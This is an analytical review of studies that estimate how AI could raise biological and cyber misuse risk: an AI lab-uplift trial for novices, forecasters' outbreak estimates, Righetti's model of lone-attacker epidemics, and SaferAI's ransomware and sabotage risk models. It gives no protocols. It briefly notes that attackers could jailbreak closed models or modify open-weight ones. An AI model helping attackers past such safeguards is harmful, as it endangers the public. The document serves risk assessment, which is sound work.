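Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, virologists did worst, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell in between. The virologists' error was mostly about novices' ability rather than AI's effect. They seem to have badly overestimated what an untrained person can do in eight weeks, with or without AI. The ratio between their forecasts with and without AI was about 1.3, which is closer than the superforecasters' ratio to both the raw result and the later pooled estimate. The sample included only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups of forecasters aren't statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence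 about virologists in general.

If the whole panel had known the true internet-only rate of 6.6% and kept its expected ratio of 2.25 between the two groups, it would have predicted about 15% for the AI group instead of 27%. Overestimating the internet-only rate therefore accounts for 12 of the 22 points of the panel's error, and overestimating how much AI would help accounts for the other 10.

This is the opposite of the error in the Institute's earlier survey, where experts underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise. The two errors partly cancel in a forecast of harm, so a forecaster who corrects only the one about test scores will overestimate the harm.

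### How the epidemic forecasts changed

The same forecasters had estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of the 77 gave new estimates after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Of those 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A fall of a third is a fairly large response to a trial of novices, because the original 0.3% also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by states and trained biologists. The estimates also converged, but people saw the trial results and the other forecasts at the same time, so the survey can't show how much they learned from the trial and how much they just moved towards the group. Agreement that comes from moving towards the group isn't a sign of accuracy.

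The trial doesn't help much in choosing between the forecasters either. The 15 people who forecast its results most accurately had initially put the risk of an outbreak at a median of 0.18%, not far from the full panel's 0.3%, and they still disagreed widely. Someone can accurately predict how novices will perform in a laboratory without any special insight into how many people want to cause an epidemic.

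### Saying in advance what each result would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of participants succeeded both with and without AI, the median estimate of annual outbreak risk was 0.3%. If success with AI rose to 25% and success without it stayed at 5%, the estimate was 0.7%. At 50% success with AI, it was 1.3%, slightly less than the 1.5% that experts in the institute's earlier survey gave for a high score on a written test. Each additional ten percentage points of success with AI therefore added about 0.2 percentage points to the estimated annual risk.

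Writing down such a rule before the results arrive makes it possible to check whether a forecaster's overall estimate equals the weighted average of her conditional ones. Suppose she accepts the three figures above and gives the results probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Her overall estimate should then be

$$0.8 \times 0.3\% + 0.15 \times 0.7\% + 0.05 \times 1.3\% = 0.41\%$$

The forecaster can't keep an overall estimate of 0.3%, because that is her estimate for the most reassuring of the three results. The panel's medians have roughly this problem. Its original median overall estimate was 0.3%, the same as its median for a repeat of the trial in which 5% succeed, although forecasters expected more than 5% to succeed. Medians needn't be consistent in this way, but a survey can flag an inconsistency in one person's answers while she can still correct it.

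A rule stated in advance also makes it harder to explain a result away. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues describe two reactions to the trial. Some people took it as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Others thought it showed only that mid-2025 models weren't good enough. Both views fit the known result, but the first predicts little improvement in a repeat with better models, while the second predicts a clear rise. Anyone who commits to one of them before the repeat can therefore turn out to be wrong.

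Forecasters can fail to follow the rule. The 2026 scenarios aren't a strict test of whether these forecasters followed it, because the result they later saw was for 2025 models.

### What the trial can't measure

The trial measures only one part of the risk, how well novices can do laboratory work with mid-2025 models. It does not measure how many people would want to cause an epidemic, whether AI would encourage more of them to try, or how far a pathogen would spread after release. Even a small rise in each person's chance of success could still matter a great deal if there were many more attempts.

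The trial left out some of what an attacker would have to do, even within the laboratory. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require participants to join them into a complete project. The virus they made is also generally simpler to produce than influenza, so the 6.6% isn't an estimate of the share of novices who could build a dangerous virus using the internet.

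Other features could make the trial understate AI's help. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study the tasks or use the models outside the sessions. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. A determined attacker might spend much longer learning to get good answers. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because they could watch a technique instead of reading a description of it.

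AI helped novices much more on computer tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task, so the computer result predicts laboratory uplift poorly. The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost when novices used them.

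Trained biologists may be better than novices at noticing wrong answers and asking useful questions, and they need less help with practical skills. METR (2026) wants trials of expert teams too, but expects them to be much harder to run. METR evaluates AI systems, and one of its researchers helped lead the novice trial.

### Evidence about newer models

No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest thing is the reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio (Rodriguez and colleagues), which examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI.

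They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Only 12 then completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But they found from the notebooks that only 29 had worked from a correct plan, so as many as 41% of those who could have succeeded did. The models had often given wrong advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better.

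This weakens the argument that tacit knowledge will keep AI from helping novices. If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task, compared with the actual rates of 16% in that group and 18% in the internet-only group. The 32% is a rough upper limit, because people who find a correct plan despite bad advice are probably more capable than the rest. Better answers to old questions also don't show what a new group of novices would do with them in a laboratory.

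After learning the 2025 results, the Institute's forecasters expected a success rate with AI of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. Although the forecasters largely agreed, the result could easily fall outside that range, because chance alone would typically move the rate in a group of 77 by about 3 percentage points. The reanalysis gives some reason to expect more than 7%.

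METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a large effect. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, but the trial of an open-weight model would have to come before release.

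## A model of lone attackers and engineered epidemics

Turning the results of a laboratory trial into an estimate of deaths requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack and what would happen if one succeeded. Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, modeled this for lone attackers. He estimated that if AI passed two specific tests and nobody added new safeguards, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

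In this model, a lone attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. An epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The model therefore focuses mainly on AI spreading existing skills to more people, and much less on AI giving experts new skills.

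### The two tests

The first test is a randomised trial with 100 people who have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" from here on). They get three months, $100,000 and access to a basic laboratory to try to produce a live virus about as complex as influenza. One group has the best AI models available in early 2026, with refusals switched off. The other has the internet and AI models from 2023. AI passes if the success rate is 10 percentage points higher in the first group, for example 11% instead of 1%.

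If the groups are equal in size, that means about five or six successes against one or none. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect or show a false one by chance, and Righetti asks readers to assume that a second team has replicated the result. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks.

In the second test, science graduates have two weeks to write an attack plan with AI's help, and a panel chosen by the US national security community scores it. AI passes if the average score is 7 out of 9. In a 2023 RAND study, teams of three with only the internet scored about 3.5.

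### The six parameters

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

He estimates the first four separately for three types of people. These are his central values, with an arrow where AI changes them:

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $A$: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
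| $L$: share able to do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| $O$: share of those who would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| $R$: number who would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The best evidence is for $A$, the number of people. Righetti took US statistics on degrees, added up the graduates of past years who are still of working age, removed those who couldn't afford an attempt, and scaled the result up to the world. The first column includes only PhDs with hands-on laboratory training. The 90% range for science graduates is 10 to 40 million, which is narrow compared with the ranges that follow.

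Experts disagree strongly about $L$, the share who could do the laboratory work. Some of the people Righetti interviewed thought even biology PhDs would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed using online resources. An earlier assessment he cites, by Rose and colleagues (2024), put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for PhDs.

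Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimated from past terrorist plots and the survey that the number still trying halves whenever the time spent doubles. Of those who put in a month, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. The survey responses imply that about 85% of the science graduates who succeed would be people willing to work for at least six months. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would therefore have to help the larger number who currently give up sooner.

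The third parameter, $O$, covers everything outside the laboratory work that could stop an attacker, such as failing to get materials or being noticed by the police. Righetti compared several kinds of crime. In a database of attempts to get unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them. He took a lower bound from assassination plots against US presidents, 2 of 32 of which injured the target, and an upper bound from sophisticated heists, 18 of 23 of which succeeded.

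This row in Righetti's summary tables gives success rates, although it is labelled "% would still be caught or stopped". Taken literally, the label would mean that the police stop two thirds of PhDs but only a quarter of science graduates. An earlier table in the same report gives almost identical numbers as success rates, and Righetti explains that PhDs should do better because they have more plausible reasons for their work. The totals confirm this reading. If the numbers are success rates, the central values give about 98,000 people able to carry out an attack, close to the 89,000 that Righetti reports. If they are failure rates, the total is about 232,000.

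The 26% also conflicts with Righetti's own description. He writes that he raised the rate for non-PhDs to 50%, because anyone who can do the laboratory work is probably more capable than average, but his tables list 26% or 33%. He leaves $O$ unchanged when AI passes the planning test, reasoning that AI's help roughly offsets the lower ability of the people it brings in. So the planning test is half of the condition but has no separate effect on the result.

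The fourth parameter, $R$, is the share of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, and estimated about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. The rate of assassination attempts on US presidents is about 0.1 per million. He chose 0.03 per million for science graduates, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3, and 0.3 per million for PhDs because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed.

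Public records are a poor guide to the number of plots, because police don't publicise every one. For one well-known poison, the United States has had about 0.3 public incidents a year this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. His central values imply that about 2.6 people worldwide try to make an epidemic weapon each year, two of them without a science degree, and that AI would double this to 5.2. Intelligence agencies may be able to check the number of attempts, which would be useful because attempts should show up long before there are enough epidemics to test the final estimate.

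The chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, $E$, is 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. Righetti multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which gives 16%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and left out the details for security reasons, so outsiders can't check this number. In the survey, answers to a related question fell into a high cluster and a low one.

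He set deaths, $D$, at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, based on the record of natural epidemics. The average depends heavily on the worst epidemics. Most of his sources imply 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 0.4 to 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

### The results are medians

Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations. The brackets contain 90% of the results.

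| | Without AI's help | With AI past both tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% [0.02%–1.4%] | 1.05% [0.15%–12.75%] |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |

In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because each epidemic is assumed to be much deadlier.

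A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths, not 2,000. Rounding explains some of the difference, but the main reason is that the 2,000 is a median and the 2.5 million is close to a mean. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution (a curve with a long upper tail) and range from 100,000 to 10 million, the median epidemic kills about 1 million people and the mean is about 2.7 million.

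Estimating lives lost from these results requires the mean across the simulations. If expected deaths are also roughly lognormal, the ranges in the table imply means about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year without AI's help and nearly 60,000 with it. Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion, is the difference between the two medians, so it is probably too low for calculating the value of delaying AI's spread.

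### Eleven times as many able people, seven times the risk

In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the number of able people by 11 but the risk by only 7. Multiplying the central values for each type of person shows why. The resulting totals differ slightly from Righetti's simulated totals, but the ratios are nearly the same.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
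| Able people, without AI's help | 20,000 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 98,000 |
| Able people, with AI | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,132,000 |
| Annual epidemic risk, without AI's help | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| Annual epidemic risk, with AI | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.14% |

Without AI's help, PhDs are a fifth of the able people but make up about three quarters of the risk, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. AI adds about a million able people, 98% of whom are not PhDs. Even after AI doubles their willingness to try, science graduates are a fifth as likely to try as PhDs, and other people a fifteenth as likely. The average able person's chance of trying therefore falls by over a third, from 0.08 to 0.05 per million per year. Because the number of able people rises 11.5-fold, the risk still rises 7.2-fold.

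The number of people who gain a capability can be a misleading measure of the danger. The 520,000 able people without a science degree are nearly half of the total but account for less than a fifth of the risk. The evidence is also weakest for this group, because the trial in the first test wouldn't include any of them.

### How much depends on who would try

Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty to two parameters, the willingness of PhDs to attack and the deaths in the worst epidemics. The top of the range is 100 times the bottom for each of these but only four times the bottom for $E$, so settling the argument about $E$ would narrow the final range much less.

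He also varied the inputs for science graduates. The median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if their laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness rises to 1 per million. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000. The combination matters because ability and intent are probably linked. People rarely spend months on something they expect to fail at, so a tool that makes success more likely may also persuade more of them to try.

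Righetti allows for this link by doubling $R$ for everyone except PhDs. The doubling is a guess, and much of the result depends on it. The next table recalculates the annual risk with the same central values, changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Without AI's help | With AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7.2 |
| AI makes nobody more willing to try | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4.4 |
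| Non-PhDs are ten times less willing to try | 0.12% | 0.33% | 2.7 |
| PhDs are no more willing than science graduates are without AI | 0.05% | 0.92% | 19 |
| Half of non-PhDs get past the other obstacles | 0.19% | 1.96% | 10 |
| AI adds only 3.2 points to science graduates' success rate | 0.16% | 0.71% | 4.5 |

Removing the assumed doubling of intent cuts the added risk by nearly half. If PhDs are assumed to be no more likely than science graduates to want to attack, the risk with AI hardly changes, but the risk without it falls by more than two thirds, so AI looks far more important. Righetti's reviewers disagreed on this point. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become terrorists, for example because they are better off, and two argued the opposite.

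The last row concerns how to apply a trial result to real attackers, since a 10-point rise in a trial isn't automatically a 10-point rise among them. Trial participants have a reason to stay for the full three months, but Righetti estimates that only 32% of would-be attackers would last that long. If AI raises success by 10 points among those who stay and does nothing for those who quit earlier, the average rise among all would-be attackers is 3.2 points. That figure is probably too low, since AI might help people who persist for a year by more than 10 points.

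### Who has access, and who is left out

Righetti estimates the risk before any new safeguards, because he wants to help decision-makers judge what safeguards would be worth. All 220 million people in the model can therefore use a capable AI that never refuses. This roughly matches the situation after an open-weight release, but not one where only vetted customers can use the AI. The 1.0% estimate therefore applies to the widest possible diffusion, and the model has no parameter for narrower access.

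It's easy to add one. If a share $s$ of would-be attackers can get unrestricted help, the central values give an annual risk of

$$0.16\% + s \times 0.98\%$$

With $s$ at 10%, the risk is about 0.25%. However, $s$ is the share of would-be attackers with access, not the share of the public. Someone willing to spend months on an attack will also try hard to get around a restriction, so $s$ could be well above 10% even if only one person in ten has access.

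The model also excludes organised groups and states. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, doesn't count because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti says his result is better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities. Including other attackers would raise the total but could make AI's relative effect look smaller, since many of them need less help. For example, suppose groups and states add 0.3% a year without AI's help and 0.45% with it. The total would then rise from 0.45% to 1.5%. That is a larger increase in percentage points than for lone attackers alone, but only a 3.3-fold rise.

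The real figures for groups and states are hard to estimate. Righetti's 0.15% for lone attackers is half of the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for all human-caused epidemics. That share is surprisingly large, because he thinks organised groups can plausibly make such weapons already, while most lone novices can't. Motive could explain part of it. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, plausibly because an epidemic would also kill their own side. A lone attacker may have no side to protect. His estimate for lone attackers may also be too high, or the experts' overall estimate too low.

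### The reviewers' estimates

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti picked experts with differing views, paid them $1,000 each and suggested they spend about five hours on it. The reviewers' combined median for the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% [0.01%–1%] to 0.6% [0.1%–3.3%] with AI that passes both tests. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. An abstract by Righetti on GovAI's website gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths, so the difference between his numbers and the reviewers' may not be meaningful.

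The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning before they gave their own numbers, which he acknowledges could have anchored them. He also co-authored the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which he used both as an input to the model and as a check on its output. All five superforecasters had taken part in that survey.

The medians also don't show how much the experts disagreed. For several parameters, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. The medians aren't very consistent with each other either. With AI, the median number of able people rose from 75,000 to 350,000 and the median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Group medians don't have to be consistent, but these aren't a sound basis for calculating deaths per epidemic.

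### Should anyone put numbers on terrorism?

Some risk analysts think a calculation like this does more harm than good. Righetti cites several contributions to the debate, including Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox's paper *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*. Engineers developed these methods for physical systems, but terrorists can change their behaviour in response to what they learn. A would-be attacker may get the idea from news coverage of AI and biology, or may switch to explosives when biological materials become harder to buy. Motives also rise and fall over time. Jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so an average over past decades can be a poor forecast for the next.

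A modeller can vary the rate of attempts, as Righetti does, and see how much the answer changes. This works for a general rise or fall in interest in attacking, but less well for an attacker who responds to a particular defence, because the modeller would have to guess the response to every policy under consideration.

A more basic problem is that no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so there is almost nothing to check the model against. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, made this point about forecasts of rare events in general. Experts with similar models have reached very different conclusions about both laboratory accidents and nuclear terrorism. Righetti answers that decision-makers have to act under this uncertainty anyway. A company that releases an AI model's weights has in effect judged the risk to be acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a number.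 A written estimate is easier to correct than a warning that AI "could help terrorists", because a critic can say which of the six parameters is wrong.

Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, whom Righetti also cites, take a position in between. They call expert judgement the main way to reduce uncertainty when data is scarce, but they want "semi-quantitative" assessments that also give weight to considerations that can't be quantified. Righetti tries to follow this by setting out the arguments for higher and lower values of a parameter before he picks one.

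Multiplying a long chain of probabilities may also give too low an estimate. People may forget that anyone who has passed the earlier steps is unusually capable, and so set each step too low, and these errors compound. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked them for an overall estimate that could differ from the model's result. Most stayed fairly close to it, but they had just seen what their own inputs implied, so their agreement is a weak check on the model. One reviewer complained, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

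Some of these objections affect the absolute numbers more than the ratio between the two scenarios. Errors in $E$ and $D$ cancel because both are the same with and without AI, but errors in $R$ don't, because AI changes which types of people can attack. Plausible changes to the central values produced ratios from 2.7 to 19. The ratio's accuracy is therefore limited by the estimates of how willing PhDs and science graduates are to attack, which better laboratory trials won't improve.

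## Nine cyberattack scenarios linked to AI test scores

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so a model of cyber risk, unlike one of engineered epidemics, can start from a record of how often attacks happen and what they cost. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and applied it to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models convert an AI system's scores on hacking tests into estimates of annual economic harm. For one kind of ransomware attack, using the most likely inputs, the estimated harm is about $104 million a year without AI, $246 million with the AI of late 2025, and $555 million with AI that has mastered the tests.

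### The six steps and the nine scenarios

The method has six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who have no useful AI. This gives the baseline.
4. Choose risk indicators, which are measurable test results that show what an AI model can do.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given test result.
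6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty into a distribution of annual harm.

A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's initial lists allow 560 combinations, of which its team kept nine. The team sorted attackers by RAND's five tiers of operational capacity.

| Attacker | Scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a company's payments |
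| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft for extortion; stealing login details to sell |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against small and medium firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity company; sabotage of a much larger one |
| OC5: a top state cyber unit | Espionage against a defence contractor |

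The team favoured common attacks and dropped any for which it expected AI to make little difference, so the average result across the nine would exaggerate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole. The team also dropped combinations it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, but one of the main worries about diffusion is that AI will make such attacks realistic. The method can't easily deal with attacks that nobody attempts today, because it multiplies a baseline by an uplift and their baseline is zero.

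### Estimating the baseline

Each scenario uses the same equation:

$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The chance of success is a product of the chances of getting through each phase of the attack. The phases come from a standard catalogue of 14 by the US nonprofit MITRE, and a phase counts only if failing at it would end the attack. If $s_i$ is success at phase $i$ and $B$ is the AI's test result, then

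$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Each estimate assumes the attacker has completed the previous phase. The equation treats every phase as either a success or a failure, so it leaves out attacks that partly succeed.

For ransomware against small and medium firms, the team began with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger operators. It assumed that about 200 of them were groups of around ten people. It estimated that about 10 of those groups, with a range of 1 to 40, choose firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in by the route the scenario assumes. The figure of 200 attempts per group per year is a compromise between three rough calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400.

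Gangs don't publish their failures, so these numbers are hard to check, but the team calculated the ransom income they imply. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year, which scales up to roughly $600 million for all affiliates. That is not far from the $813 million that victims worldwide reportedly paid in 2024. However, ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The rest is the estimated cost of recovery, which is probably too high for a typical attack because it comes from a survey that asked companies about their most significant one.

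An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice errors, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about that reviewer, but the team tested only one person this way.

### Where wider access enters the model

For each question, the experts who estimated AI's effect assumed that attackers had an AI and that a given test task was the hardest it could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimated the value of a quantity under those assumptions.

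Diffusion matters most for the two frequency quantities, the number of attackers and the number of attempts. Experts were told to consider both scale (AI lets attackers do more) and access (AI draws in less skilled people). Both effects go into the same estimates, so nobody can separate them afterwards. An expert who expects existing gangs to expand could give the same number as one who expects many newcomers.

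In a workshop on the ransomware scenario, experts disagreed about how many newcomers AI would bring. Some argued that the main barrier isn't technical, because one ransomware operator required a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates, and an unknown group may struggle to convince victims that its threats are credible. Others thought that newcomers could work without an operator, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. A third possibility was that existing gangs would switch to this kind of attack, which would increase harm in this scenario, though some of the increase would be harm shifted from other kinds of crime.

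The team assumed that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. They considered including the probability of getting this access, but left it out because determined users could still jailbreak frontier models. The estimates therefore describe complete diffusion among these attackers. A later risk model reuses the estimates to compare different terms of access.

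### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine agreed. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium firms. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five test tasks for each of ten quantities. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between those two, and written reasons. They then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and gave final estimates.

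For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of human experts. The team prompted the model to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The team also ran this process on the ransomware scenario to compare the simulated experts with the real ones.

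The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

So the simulated experts are least reliable for the inputs that matter most to diffusion. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. But there is no record of actual AI-assisted attacks to check either group against, and the human answers had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every test task. A few very high estimates also pull the human average above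 the middle half of the distribution.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because five prompts to one language model don't produce five independent opinions. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder test task, which makes no sense because, under the question's premise, an AI that can solve the harder task can also solve the easier ones.

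### From a test score to annual harm

The team used two tests as risk indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, which the team ranked by difficulty with the help of a language model. The team used two scores to represent the AI of late 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on the Cybench tasks it attempted, and an OpenAI coding agent's 12.5% on BountyBench.

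The table gives the most likely values for ransomware against small and medium firms. The two columns with AI use the simulated experts' estimates.

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that has mastered the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
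| Annual harm | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success in nine phases. The lowest at baseline are execution (50%) and initial access (60%), which rise to 61% and 66% with the AI of late 2025. Nobody estimated AI's effect on the four phases that already had at least an 85% chance of success (discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration), so the calculation keeps them at their baseline values. Damage is the cost of recovery plus the expected ransom payment. With the AI of late 2025, recovery costs $703,000, and the victim has a 34% chance of paying an average ransom of $627,000.

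Because the factors multiply, the team used logarithms to divide the increase among them. If $B_i$ is the value of factor $i$ without AI and $U_i$ is its value with AI, the factor's share is

$$\frac{\ln(U_i/B_i)}{\sum_j \ln(U_j/B_j)}$$

For the values in the table, the higher chance of success accounts for 57% of the increase with the AI of late 2025, and the larger number of groups accounts for 21%. With AI that has mastered the tests, the shares are 44% and 34%, so the number of attackers matters more when AI is more capable.

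If the number of groups stayed at 10, harm with the most capable AI would be $313 million instead of $555 million. Extra attackers could therefore add at most $242 million to the total harm from cybercrime in this example. They would add less if they were all existing gangs switching from other attacks, which is plausible because the team thinks there are about 200 groups of this size and only 10 carry out this attack.

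### How repeated sampling shows the uncertainty

The team built each scenario as a Bayesian network to keep track of how uncertain the inputs are. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities depend on which. In these scenarios, arrows run from the test results to the inputs, including the number of attackers and the phases of the attack, and from the inputs to annual harm.

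Once someone enters the test results, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. It repeats this 100,000 times. Using only one expert's ranges each time preserves correlations between estimates, for example if experts who expect more attackers also expect more attempts.

The ranges are often lopsided. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the team used a distribution with a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a maximum $b$. Its mean is $(a+4m+b)/6$. If the number of groups is at least 1, most likely 10 and at most 40, the mean is 13.5.

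In the ransomware scenario, 90% of the results with the AI of late 2025 fall between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold range. With AI that has mastered the tests, they fall between $30 million and $2.9 billion. These ranges show uncertainty about average annual harm, not variation from year to year, so $2.9 billion is a high estimate of the average rather than the cost of an unusually bad year.

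The most common result with the AI of late 2025 is $103 million, well below the $246 million from multiplying the most likely values. A low draw for any one phase lowers the whole product, and with nine phases that happens often. The team compares the mean with AI to the mean without it, so the closeness of this $103 million to the simple baseline of $104 million does not show that AI makes no difference.

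The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. But the lower end of a range can support a cautious claim, for example that average annual harm from this attack would very probably exceed $30 million if all the groups had AI that could master the tests.

### Results for different attackers

With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped attackers personalise emails and research their targets. Estimated harm rose further with AI that had mastered the tests, and the increase may come in jumps. In the scenario with the larger electricity company, the simulated experts thought the AI of late 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks but AI that had mastered the tests probably could.

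No single factor explains the increases. The number of attacks grew most in amateur phishing and data theft, which fits the idea that AI lets low-skilled criminals launch more attacks. But the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected more attempts to raise the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. The chance of success rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage.

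The uplift from AI had no clear relation to the attacker's tier. This is weak evidence about who gains most from diffusion, because the scenarios for different tiers also differ in target and type of attack. A fair comparison would use the same attack for each tier.

The team paired some scenarios to see whether AI helps attackers attack bigger targets. In the ransomware pair, the number of groups attacking small and medium firms rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. In the sabotage pair, more capable AI drew relatively more attackers to the larger electricity company, but successful attacks grew more against the smaller one. Both scenarios in each pair involve attackers of the same tier, so they don't show whether AI would let a weaker group attack a target that only stronger groups can reach today.

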